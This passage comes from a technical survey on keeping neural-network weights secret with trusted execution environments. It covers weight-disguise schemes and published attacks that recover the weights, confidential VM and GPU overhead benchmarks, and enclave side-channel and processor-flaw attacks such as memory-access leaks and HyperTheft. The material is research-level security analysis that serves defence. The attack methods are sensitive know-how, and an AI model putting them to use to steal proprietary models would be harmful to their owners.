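In six tests on classification, image segmentation and image generation, the attack matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. The attacker needs the exact public model the provider started from, but no queries or training data, so a query limit in the enclave would not help.

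A provider could use many mask directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this with BERT-Base on a two-class sentiment task. With 64 directions, the stolen copy gave the same answer as the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512, this fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, although the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns. But each direction adds about 1,536 multiplications per token in the TEE. Beyond 384 directions, the correction takes more computation than the layer, so with 512 the TEE would save time by computing the layer itself.

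### One formula for most of the schemes

Zhou and colleagues showed in September 2026 that ArrowCloak and most of the earlier schemes are special cases of one formula:

W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ

S is a sparse mask, which changes only a few weights. L is a low-rank mask, D scales the columns, and Π shuffles them. TransLinkGuard uses only Π, SOTER and TSQP use only D, LoRO uses only L, and ArrowCloak uses L, D and Π. Combining more of these steps in any order gives nothing new, because two shuffles make one shuffle, two scalings make one scaling, and the sum of a few low-rank masks is still low-rank. The formula is therefore the strongest disguise a designer can build from these four parts while keeping the correction fast to compute, and Zhou and colleagues call it the "security boundary" of the family.

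They then broke the full formula with an attack called Collapse. It assumes that:

- the provider fine-tuned a public model that the attacker can identify;
- the attacker follows the protocol but records everything outside the TEE;
- the TEE itself is secure, including against attacks based on timing or power use;
- the attacker has labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the training set;
- the TEE renews L, D and Π from time to time but keeps S, so the attacker sees several disguised versions of the same weights.

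Renewing the secrets gives the attacker more versions to compare, although it is normally good practice. Collapse first matches columns in different versions that come from the same private column. If k columns from one version and k from another come from the same k private columns, together they span k + 2r dimensions, with k for the columns themselves and r for each version's mask. Each column without a partner adds one more dimension. By counting dimensions and swapping columns, the attacker can fully align the two versions.

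Next, the attacker finds the masks. Two separate groups of private columns have almost nothing in common, so any directions they share once disguised must come from the masks. With four versions lined up, the attacker can calculate each column's mask and subtract it. The columns are then only scaled and shuffled, apart from the few weights changed by S. To complete the attack, the attacker matches the columns to the public model and trains briefly.

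Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, in ten combinations of model and task. The stolen copies had the following average accuracy:

| Protection | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.1% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| LoRO | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| All four parts of the formula combined | 90.0% |
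| Whole model hidden | 62.5% |

The LoRO paper had reported that stolen copies were only 0.94 times as accurate as copies of a hidden model, but the ratio here is 1.45.

The experiments test the formulas, not complete products, and each accuracy figure comes from a single run. For TSQP, Zhou and colleagues tested only the scaling step. The attacks also depend on the public model. If a provider trained its network from scratch, the attacker would have nothing to match the columns to, although the steps that remove the low-rank masks would still work. Keeping one fixed disguise would leave Collapse with no other versions to compare, but ArrowRevelio requires only one.

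ShadowNet and GroupCover do not fit the formula. ShadowNet's mask is not low-rank, but the GPU receives information about it. GroupCover mixes columns, which hides their individual directions. Zhou and colleagues did not attack GroupCover, but they point out that it groups columns by how far apart they are instead of at random. Since fine-tuning barely changes the columns, an attacker could use the public model to guess the groups.

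Zhou and colleagues also propose an extension in which every exposed column combines two private ones, with the rows mixed in the same way. Undoing the mixing takes only a few operations per number, and a BERT-Base block took 903 milliseconds, about as long as with ArrowCloak. Copies stolen with Collapse averaged 62.2%, no better than copies of a hidden model. But Collapse was built for columns that are not mixed, and they did not adapt it to the new scheme. ArrowCloak also looked secure when its designers tested it against ArrowMatch. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the extension is secure in general.

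### Amulet: masks that cancel between layers

In all the schemes above, data returns to the TEE at every layer. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for language models, attributes the high overhead of the more secure schemes to these frequent exchanges. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduces them to two per query, one at the start and one at the end.

Amulet can use matrices full of random numbers because the TEE never has to undo them between layers. The GPU receives

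Wᵢ′ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ

for each layer i. The data arrives already multiplied by Qᵢ₋₁, which cancels against Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹. It leaves multiplied by Qᵢ, which the next layer's weights cancel in turn. The TEE masks the original input and unmasks the final output.

Activation functions such as ReLU give the wrong result when applied to numbers that the dense mask has mixed together. Before each ReLU, the GPU therefore multiplies the data by matrices that the TEE has prepared. These replace the dense mask with shuffling and positive scaling, under which ReLU still works correctly. Afterwards, the GPU restores the dense mask. This takes four extra matrix multiplications.

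Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10870H, which has the older version of SGX, and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super, processing one input at a time. Accuracy did not change, but inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the unprotected GPU. Amulet was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole network in the enclave, though this comparison covers only image networks because the transformers did not fit in the enclave. It was also 1.5 to 3 times faster than TEESlice and TSQP.

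These times exclude preparation. The TEE disguises the model only once, which takes 0.07 seconds for ResNet-18 and about 4.5 for the smallest GPT-2. Each query also needs fresh random matrices, which take another 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 and 0.7 for GPT-2. Disguising the model also increases its storage, from 43 MB to 56 MB for ResNet-18 and from 90 MB to 266 MB for ResNet-50, mainly because of the matrices used around each ReLU. A device that prepared many queries in advance would need a new set of these matrices for each query.

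An attacker can always learn the rank of Wᵢ (its number of independent columns) from Wᵢ′, because multiplying a matrix by invertible ones never changes its rank. Knowing the rank alone would not help anyone steal a model, but it means that Mao and colleagues cannot be literally right when they claim to prove that an attacker learns nothing about the weights, however many queries they make.

The matrices around ReLU look like a more serious problem. One of those that the GPU receives is

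M₂ = (Q⁻¹π₂ ⊗ R₃)π₄

where Q is the layer's secret mask, π₂ and π₄ shuffle columns, and R₃ contains random positive numbers. The symbol ⊗ means that every number in Q⁻¹π₂ is replaced by that number times the whole of R₃. If R₃ has t rows, then every t-th entry in a column of M₂, read in order, gives a column of Q⁻¹ multiplied by a constant. An attacker could therefore read off all the columns of Q⁻¹, though not their order or exact lengths.

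An attacker who had the masks on both sides of a layer could remove them, leaving the private weights only shuffled and scaled. In a ReLU network, this just renumbers and rescales the neurons, so the answers stay the same if the attacker treats neighbouring layers consistently. This is a calculation from the published formulas, not a demonstrated attack, and it would need testing on Amulet's code. Still, it suggests that a provider should not yet rely on the proof.

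Zhou and colleagues do not discuss Amulet, and their analysis does not apply to it directly because Amulet mixes every column with all the others. Its weights therefore do not fit the formula (W + S + L)DΠ, and Collapse would have no individual columns to line up. Their result neither breaks Amulet nor supports its security claim.

### MirageNet: one mask for a whole layer

*MirageNet* is a design for convolutional networks from January 2026. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, subtract a secret mask m from every filter in a layer:

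Wᵢ′ = Wᵢ − m

The mask is a weighted sum of several random filters. The GPU also receives these filters, mixed with decoys, and applies all of them to the input. The TEE stores which filters make up the mask and their weights, so it can compute the same weighted sum of their outputs and restore the missing part of each result. The design also shuffles the filters and the input channels within them.

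Zheng and colleagues report that MirageNet reached 71% of the throughput of the same TEE and GPU set-up without the disguise, and GroupCover reached 56%. These averages are for one network, AlexNet, on two datasets of small images. The undisguised version processed about 8,000 images a second, MirageNet 5,500 to 5,900, and GroupCover 4,400 to 4,600. The paper does not name the hardware or compare MirageNet with an unprotected GPU, and its abstract still contains a placeholder next to the main efficiency figure.

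The security results are expressed relative to an attack on a fully hidden model:

| Protection | Relative accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| SOTER | 2.25 |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| MirageNet | 0.56 |

A figure of 0.56 means that the attacker did worse with the disguised weights than without them. Any attacker can ignore those weights, so no disguise can push the figure for the best attack below 1. The result shows that this attack failed, but it is only weak evidence that a better one would fail too.

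A better one may be simple. Every filter in a layer has the same mask, so subtracting one exposed filter from another removes it:

Wᵢ′ − Wⱼ′ = Wᵢ − Wⱼ

The attacker could compare these differences with the corresponding differences in the public model. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the filters resemble public ones, but do not report a test on the differences.

Zhou and colleagues do not mention MirageNet either, but part of their analysis applies to it. A mask that is the same in every column is the simplest kind of low-rank mask (r = 1), and both Collapse and ArrowRevelio are built to remove low-rank masks. The shuffled input channels are an additional obstacle, because the formula shuffles only columns. An attacker would also have to work out the channel order, so the existing attacks would need changes before they could recover a complete model.

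MirageNet's published algorithms are also inconsistent about how to hide the inputs. During preparation, the TEE draws one random mask and stores its effect. During inference, it draws a new mask for each input but still subtracts the stored effect, so the result is correct only if the two masks are the same. An implementation that reused the stored mask would have a simpler version of the weakness that Saini and colleagues exploited in schemes with reused noise.

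## Confidential virtual machines and GPUs that hold the whole model

The split and disguised designs exist because early TEEs were too small and too slow to run a whole network. Newer server hardware has mostly removed that problem. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine instead of a single program, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. A provider with this hardware can put every weight inside the TEE and run the model unchanged.

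### Protecting a whole virtual machine

A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies run many of them on each server under a program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. With TDX, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory using keys the hypervisor never has and detects attempts to alter that memory. SEV-SNP uses similar mechanisms.

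In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran the same language models in SGX and TDX. They found TDX much easier to use because it runs ordinary Linux and standard AI software. For SGX they needed Gramine, a library operating system. A program can slow down considerably when it requests a system function that Gramine does not fully support.

TDX is less strict than SGX because its virtual machine contains a full operating system and background services, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. An SGX enclave contains just the program and a small library. Gramine also encrypts files automatically, whereas a TDX user has to set up disk encryption.

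### Extending the protection to the GPU

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. It treats the GPU package, meaning the chip and the memory mounted beside it, as the protected area. The H100 doesn't encrypt this memory, so it can compute on unencrypted numbers at its normal speed. According to the blog post *GPU Confidential Computing*, Nvidia considers the memory safe from everyday physical attack tools. Chrapek and colleagues write that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, which the H100 leaves unprotected.

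The GPU still has to exchange data with the CPU, but TDX and SEV-SNP prevent any device from reading a virtual machine's private memory. The two processors therefore use a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The CPU encrypts data and writes it to the buffer, and the GPU copies it out and decrypts it. Data returning from the GPU takes the same route in reverse. The CPU also encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU.

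### One request from start to finish

The steps below combine the key-release procedure in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* with the chat prototype that Biderman, Narayan and Ré built on an H100 and an AMD processor in *Mind the Trust Gap*. The first four happen once, when the server starts.

1. Start-up. The CPU measures the virtual machine's software as it loads. The GPU checks its firmware, clears its memory and sets up a hardware firewall before it accepts a connection. Nvidia's driver, inside the virtual machine, then opens an encrypted session with the GPU.

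2. Attestation. A program in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from both processors and sends it to a key broker, a server that controls the key to the encrypted weights. The GPU's evidence carries a signature from a private key that Nvidia fused into the chip during manufacture. A verification service compares the evidence with the expected values, and may pass parts of it to services run by Nvidia or Intel.

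3. Key release. If the evidence is valid, the broker sends the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory. The order matters, because a provider that released the key first and checked afterwards could already have given its weights to an attacker.

4. Loading. The CPU encrypts the weights again for the trip through the bounce buffer. The GPU decrypts them and keeps them in its own memory.

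5. Connecting. The user's device asks for attestation of its own and agrees on a fresh encryption key with the virtual machine. In the prototype, attestation took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat.

6. Sending the prompt. The device encrypts the prompt, and only the virtual machine can decrypt it. The virtual machine converts the text into tokens and passes them to the GPU in encrypted form.

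7. Computing. The CPU sends encrypted commands, and the GPU runs the model. After each step, the GPU returns the new token through the bounce buffer.

8. Returning the answer. The virtual machine turns the tokens back into text, encrypts it with the key from step 5 and sends it to the user.

### Where the time goes

Copying weights through the bounce buffer is slow, but it rarely affects a running model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid timed transfers to a B200 GPU. Large encrypted copies ran at about 10 GB a second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, so loading it would take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of 3. After that the weights stay on the GPU, and copying a 1,000-token prompt moves only about 4 KB.

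The CPU's commands to the GPU add more delay in daily use. Generating each token requires many small commands, and each took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model and issues 181 commands per step. Protection lengthened each step from 2.64 milliseconds to 6.36. They also tried CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of commands so that the CPU can start it with one command. Each step then took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without.

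The 12 extra microseconds per command account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added in the first test, so sending many commands in a row must cause further delays. Sending fewer commands would reduce both delays. Faster encryption would barely help, since encryption used about 0.5% of the CPU's time while a real model generated text.

Confidential mode causes a third delay by leaving the GPU idle between steps. Normally, the GPU can start its next step while the CPU is still copying the last token, but in confidential mode this copy blocks the program that schedules the GPU's work. Moving the copy to a separate CPU thread solves the problem but requires changing the serving software.

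### Overhead on CPUs

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Intel Xeon servers. They measured throughput in batches of six and latency with one request at a time, using prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128. On a single 32-core processor, the overheads compared with the same machine without a TEE or a virtual machine were:

| Set-up | Overhead |
|---|---|
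| Ordinary virtual machine | 1.8–5.4% |
| SGX with Gramine | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX | 5.5–10.7% |

Part of TDX's overhead therefore comes from using a virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, TDX's overhead was 3.0% to 7.0%. Over a wider range of settings, the researchers put the overhead of CPU TEEs at less than 10% for throughput and less than 20% for latency.

The smallest of these models needs about 14 GB for its weights, roughly 150 times what fits in an early SGX enclave. Running them in enclaves has become practical because enclave memory has grown and recent Intel server processors include AMX, a unit that speeds up matrix multiplication.

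A GPU is much faster than a CPU but may cost more for light use. At Google Cloud's prices, the 7-billion-weight model cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential H100 as on a CPU with TDX. The CPU's cost advantage shrank as batches grew, until the two cost about the same at a batch size of 128. It also disappeared quickly with longer prompts. A provider with a small model and few users could therefore hide all its weights without a GPU.

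### Overhead on GPUs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, reported that confidential mode added less than 7% overhead for most typical queries. It tested the H100 and the H200, which has more memory, and compared each with the same GPU with confidential mode off. With one request at a time, the H100 lost 6.8% of its throughput on Llama 3.1 8B, 4.6% on the 14-billion-weight Phi-3 and nothing measurable on Llama 3.1 70B. The H200 lost 8.8%, 6.2% and 2.3% on the same models.

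Zhu and colleagues conclude that overhead falls as models grow. Their H100 figures suggest a nearly fixed delay per token, about 0.55 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.69 for the 14-billion one. But the 70-billion model ran unusually slowly in their set-up, taking about 400 milliseconds per token (2.5 tokens a second), so a delay of 0.6 milliseconds would add only 0.15%. The percentage would be larger for a faster version of the same model.

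The wait for the first token grew more, by 18% to 26% for the two smaller models, but the added time was small. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the H100, the wait rose from 24 to 29 milliseconds.

Chrapek and colleagues found similar losses when they ran Llama 2 7B on an H100 rented from Microsoft. Throughput was 4.4% to 7.5% lower than on the equivalent unprotected machine, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts.

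A third H100 test was less favourable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used a Google Cloud machine and sent requests at a steady rate. Protection cut throughput by 15% for Mistral-7B at ten requests a second and by 17% for Qwen3-30B at five, measured against the unprotected speed as in the other studies. They report the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected speed. The average wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28% for the two models. They didn't trace the cause, so it is unclear how much of the loss better software could recover.

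The Blackwell benchmark, published in August 2026, shows how much software matters. Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected virtual machines on the same server, running the models in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns, but they also report large ones.

| Model | B200 GPUs | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
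|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SGLang as released | 1 | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 32 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | 32 | About 3% |
| The same, with answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 32 | 14% |

The first two rows use different models, and the larger one would have had a smaller percentage loss anyway. A separate measurement is better evidence for the modified software. On a single GPU, the software cut the time per token under protection from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without protection.

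The difference between the last two rows comes from NVLink. MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion weights spread over several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, which lowers the bandwidth by about 10% to 18%. Processing a prompt involves large exchanges that the GPUs have to wait for, while generating a token involves only small ones. When the answer is short, the prompt accounts for more of the total time. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the speed.

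Nvidia's own results are similar. In its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (July 2026), a server with newer B300 GPUs lost 1.0% to 7.5% of its throughput on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. The loss was largest with 128 simultaneous requests and 1,024-token prompts. Nvidia advertises "up to" 98% of unprotected performance, which is close to the best of these results.

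### Workloads that slow down much more

Overheads become much larger when a workload keeps moving data across an encrypted connection, or when the software does not support the hardware properly.

On a server with two CPUs, TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%. Data sent between the CPUs has to be encrypted, but Chrapek and colleagues attribute most of SGX's overhead to memory placement. SGX presents the memory of both CPUs as a single block, so a program's data may all be stored in one CPU's memory. A setting that divides each CPU's memory into zones, normally meant to speed up AI, raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%.

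Turning off AMX also raised latency for models with 8-bit weights, by up to 1,700% compared with an ordinary virtual machine that used AMX. This happened because the software had no efficient 8-bit code for processors without AMX, not because of encryption.

Training on several H100-class GPUs can be slower still. *GPU Confidential Computing* cites a 2025 study in which training steps on four protected GPUs took 8 times as long on average, and 41.6 times in the worst case. After each step, the GPUs have to combine the changes that each one proposes for the weights. With N GPUs and S bytes of changes, a common method has each GPU send

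2 × (N − 1) / N × S

bytes. A model with 1 billion 16-bit weights has 2 GB of changes, so with four GPUs each sends 3 GB per step. At the 4 GB a second that Nvidia gives for the H100's encrypted path, this takes 0.75 seconds, while the computation might take 0.1. Running a finished model on one GPU avoids this traffic entirely.

Blackwell's encrypted NVLink reduces the problem because the data no longer passes through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-weight model on eight B200s, and each step took 13% longer with protection. With 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown was 24% because the computation was faster, so communication made up more of each step's time.

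Training or serving across several servers is still harder. Large clusters normally transfer data directly between GPUs and the network. Confidential mode blocks these transfers, so the data has to travel through the CPUs and their bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this reduces speed. A new standard called TDISP would let a virtual machine admit a GPU or network card into its protected area and avoid the bounce buffer, but their system did not yet support it.

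### Who still has to be trusted

Anyone who relies on these machines must first trust the chip makers, because Intel or AMD, and Nvidia, design the protection, write the firmware and create the keys behind every attestation. Biderman and colleagues state that their design depends on trusting Nvidia and AMD. Their demonstration also required trust in Microsoft, because it ran on a Microsoft server whose virtual machine included closed-source code that they could not inspect.

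The provider also depends on whoever runs the key broker. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, confidential computing does not protect against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. Such an administrator could add a malicious virtual machine to the approved list and have the weights sent to it. The provider can keep the broker on its own premises, but the server then needs to connect to it at start-up.

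The software inside the virtual machine needs the same scrutiny. Attestation proves which program is running, but that program can still leak weights through a bug or log users' prompts. Nvidia also excludes side channels (leaks through timing, for example) and physical attacks from its threat model. The server's operator cannot read the weights but can still switch the machine off.

Users want proof that the software will not store their prompts, and providers want proof that the machine will not reveal the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* therefore argues that attestation must be mutual. Even mutual attestation does not stop a customer from using the model's answers to copy it.

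### Use by AI companies and cloud providers

AI companies are interested in confidential computing partly to protect their own weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt it. The announcement accompanies a technical report, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Anthropic says it is researching and building the technology, so the announcement does not show that its models already run this way.

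The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains why protecting model weights fits together with protecting users' prompts. If the weights are unencrypted only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same protection that guards the prompts.

Some companies have placed proprietary models on customers' premises. Nvidia lists a product from Dell and SpaceXAI that uses Blackwell GPUs to protect a model's weights inside a customer's data centre. MLCapsule addressed the same problem on a desktop. Another of Nvidia's examples, from the speech company Deepgram, keeps both the weights and the customer's recordings encrypted.

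In October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run models without a hypervisor on dedicated servers that someone else owns. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the AI company Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service, and that Google Cloud is extending its support for confidential computing to machines with 72 linked GPUs. Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave also support Nvidia's confidential mode. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, treats 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack as a single protected area.

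These accounts come mostly from companies that sell the technology or services built on it. They show that the hardware is available and that developers want to use it to protect their weights, but they are not independent tests of its security.

### Where split designs are still needed

A provider with a confidential GPU no longer has much reason to split a model or disguise its weights. The table compares times with those on an unprotected GPU.

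| Design and test | Private weights outside the TEE | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Slalom, VGG-16 | All, readable | About 10 |
| TEESlice, ResNet-18 | None | 4–6 |
| Amulet, several networks | All, disguised | 2.8–4.8 |
| Confidential GPU, language models | None | 1.01–1.2 in most tests, 1.6 with unmodified software |

The comparison is rough. The older designs ran small networks on desktop or laptop hardware, and a small network spends more of its time on communication. Biderman and colleagues saw the same effect on a confidential H100, where protection reduced throughput by 22% for a 3-billion-weight model and by 0.3% for a 32-billion-weight one. But the times for the three older designs leave out the preparation they need for each input, which a confidential GPU does not require. A confidential GPU also places no restrictions on training and does not reduce accuracy.

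However, the server needs both a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP and a supported GPU. The A100, an older data-centre GPU, has no confidential mode. The supported Blackwell GPUs include a standalone card, the RTX PRO 6000, so a company does not need an eight-GPU server, but an ordinary gaming PC does not qualify. A provider whose customers have only ordinary PCs still has to choose between a small model that fits in a TEE, a public backbone with private layers, and disguised weights that an attacker may recover.

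Phones are in much the same position. Arm, whose designs most phone processors use, has a counterpart to TDX called the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Chrapek and colleagues left Arm out of their 2025 study because cloud companies did not widely offer its TEEs. To protect a model on a phone, the processor would need CCA, the phone's maker would have to let app developers use it, and the protection would have to cover the phone's GPU or AI accelerator. Most makers do not give app developers access to the older TrustZone. It is unclear whether any phone on sale meets all three conditions, so a provider cannot yet design an app that depends on CCA.

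A phone can instead send its requests to a confidential server, so the weights never reach the phone. Apple does this with Private Cloud Compute for requests the device can't handle, and Nvidia says its GPUs will help expand the service. But the user needs a connection, and the input leaves the device, which on-device designs such as MLCapsule and eNNclave were built to avoid.

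## Attacks on the enclave itself

Every design discussed so far assumes that whoever controls the machine cannot see inside the TEE. Researchers have defeated this protection by watching which memory addresses an enclave uses, exploiting flaws in processors, comparing encrypted values, and attaching small circuit boards to the memory. Programmers or manufacturers can often fix the weaknesses behind the attacks that need only software. Other attacks need brief access to the hardware, and manufacturers do not plan to fix them on current chips.

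### Memory-access patterns

SGX encrypts the contents of enclave memory, but the operating system still manages the pages. It can remove a page and see when the enclave next tries to use it. If the enclave's next step depends on a secret, the sequence of page accesses reveals something about it. Schlögl and Böhme avoided paging in eNNclave partly for this reason, but a hostile operating system can remove pages even when the program fits in enclave memory.

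Most of a neural network leaks nothing in this way, because a matrix multiplication reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the numbers are. ReLU can leak because programmers often write it as a branch that replaces a number with zero only if it is negative. The enclave then writes to memory for some neurons and not for others, so an observer learns which neurons are active, though not their values. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring numbers, often contains a similar branch.

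*PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople et al., 2018) showed that an enclave's memory accesses are enough to guess what a user has submitted. The attacker runs the server and also poses as an ordinary customer. The attacker sends in images, records the enclave's memory accesses, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from which neurons near the end of the network are active. After 10,000 images, the classifier was right 97% of the time for handwritten digits and 71% for CIFAR-10, compared with 99% and 79% for the networks. These results assume the worst case, in which the attacker sees every complete memory address. Page requests show only which 4 KB page the enclave used, although in one example even this revealed which way a branch went.

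Grover and colleagues' system, Privado, removes the branches by replacing each one with a conditional move, an instruction that chooses between two values inside the processor and touches the same memory either way. Privado converts the Torch framework automatically, so the model's developer does not have to rewrite anything. The researchers recorded every instruction and memory address for their test images and found no remaining differences. They did not address timing, which could still leak information.

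The conversion added only about 1% to the running time, because over 90% of a typical network's computation is matrix multiplication, which needs no change. With SGX included, 11 networks took 17% longer on average than unmodified Torch on the same processor core. Paging caused nearly all of this slowdown. Networks that fit in enclave memory ran slightly faster than they did outside the enclave, while AlexNet took 90% longer.

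Grover and colleagues point out that neither Slalom nor MLCapsule closes this leak. The leak matters more for Slalom, because Slalom is meant to hide the input from the server's operator and its enclave computes the steps that tend to contain branches. In MLCapsule, the person who controls the machine normally supplies the input, so they gain nothing by learning it.

But the same leak can expose weights. As in the exact extraction attacks on small dense networks, an attacker who finds enough of the inputs at which a neuron switches on or off can calculate its weights, though here only up to a common scale factor. The attacker sees the switch directly in the memory accesses instead of inferring it from the network's outputs. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports recovering weights from SGX enclaves by observing activation functions. It also reports that functions with revealing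 access patterns are widespread in popular frameworks, sometimes because of the underlying math libraries.

Returning only labels would not protect MLCapsule or eNNclave from this attack, because the attacker observes memory accesses rather than the network's output. eNNclave is more exposed because the attacker can send any features directly to its private layers. Branch-free code should prevent the attack with little slowdown, as long as it covers every function the network uses.

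Other parts of a system can also leak through access patterns. *DNN Latency Sequencing* describes how to extract a network's architecture from an SGX enclave by interrupting it after every instruction. MLCapsule already treats the architecture as public. For language models, the weak point may be the tokenizer, which looks up pieces of text in a table. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from TDX virtual machines by observing how the tokenizer used the processor's cache. A confidential GPU would not prevent this if the CPU still tokenizes the text.

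### Flaws in the processor

Careful programming does not protect an enclave if the processor itself leaks the enclave's memory. Foreshadow, which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2018, was the first major example. Processors save time by running instructions before checking whether they are allowed, then discarding the results if they are not. This discarded work leaves traces in the cache, which Foreshadow used to read data from SGX enclaves. The attacker had to run software on the machine but did not have to open its case.

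Unmitigated Risk describes Foreshadow as able to read arbitrary SGX memory, including that of the Intel enclave that signs attestations. An attacker who has that enclave's key can pretend to be a genuine enclave and ask the provider for the weights. Hanzlik and colleagues therefore call the attack "devastating" and warn that nobody should use the SGX generation on which they built MLCapsule.

Intel responded by updating the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level program, to clear the affected cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. Attestation includes the version of the processor's security updates, so a provider can refuse to send weights to a machine that lacks the fix. This check fails if the list of accepted versions includes vulnerable ones. Unmitigated Risk cites SGX.Fail, a 2022 study that found vulnerable machines were still trusted months after researchers had disclosed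 their flaws.

The same blog lists later flaws affecting SGX: Plundervolt, ZombieLoad and RIDL in 2019, ÆPIC Leak in 2022 and Downfall in 2023. In March 2026, a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost Intel PC processors. The key is part of the hardware, so Intel cannot replace it with an update.

Protected virtual machines have similar problems. Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP show how much a malicious host can do without touching the hardware:

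- *Mior* (2026) interferes with the start-up of AMD's protection. A small security processor normally sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The attacker redirects that processor's reads and writes to a device under their own control, so the start-up checks pass but the real table is never ready. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge a valid attestation.
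- *SKYFALL* reads data left in the processor's cache. AMD speeds up cache lookups with a short code computed from each address, and two addresses can have the same code. By choosing an address whose code matches that of protected data, privileged software can recover part of a virtual machine's state. The attack relies partly on gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of flaws. AMD has registered the new flaw as CVE-2026-40671.

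Neither attack targeted a neural network. But an attacker who can read a virtual machine's memory can take the weights while the CPU prepares them for the GPU, and one who can forge an attestation can have the weights sent to an unprotected machine.

### Patterns in encrypted memory

An attacker can sometimes learn from encrypted data without decrypting it. Several newer TEEs, including SEV-SNP, TDX and the SGX on recent servers, use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. In simplified form, the processor encrypts a value v at address a as

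c = P(v ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

where P is the encryption function, T(a) is a mask computed from the address, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. If the ciphertext at an address stays the same after a write, the attacker knows that the program wrote the same value again.

Early SGX chips did not have this weakness, because their version counters also made each encryption different. Intel dropped those counters when it enlarged enclave memory.

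*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used these repetitions to copy networks. The weights leave few traces because the program loads them before it starts computing, so the attacker records repeated values among the intermediate results, which depend on the weights. This is too little information to recover each weight, so HyperTheft generates different weights that perform the same task.

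It does so with a second neural network that takes a record of repetitions as input and produces the weights of a small substitute model. The attacker trains this generator on their own networks, using the same general kind of data as the target, such as natural photos. Training takes about 7.5 hours on one consumer GPU at the reported speed. The attacker then observes the protected network while other people use it. The attacker sends no queries and does not need to know the network's architecture.

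| Protected ResNet's task | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two handwritten digits | 94–98% | 84–91% | 50% |
| Two types of chest X-ray | 90–95% | 86–89% | 50% |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | 90–95% | 78–82% | 50% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, single copies | 90–95% | 68–73% | 10% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, vote among 21 copies | 90–95% | 91–94% | 10% |

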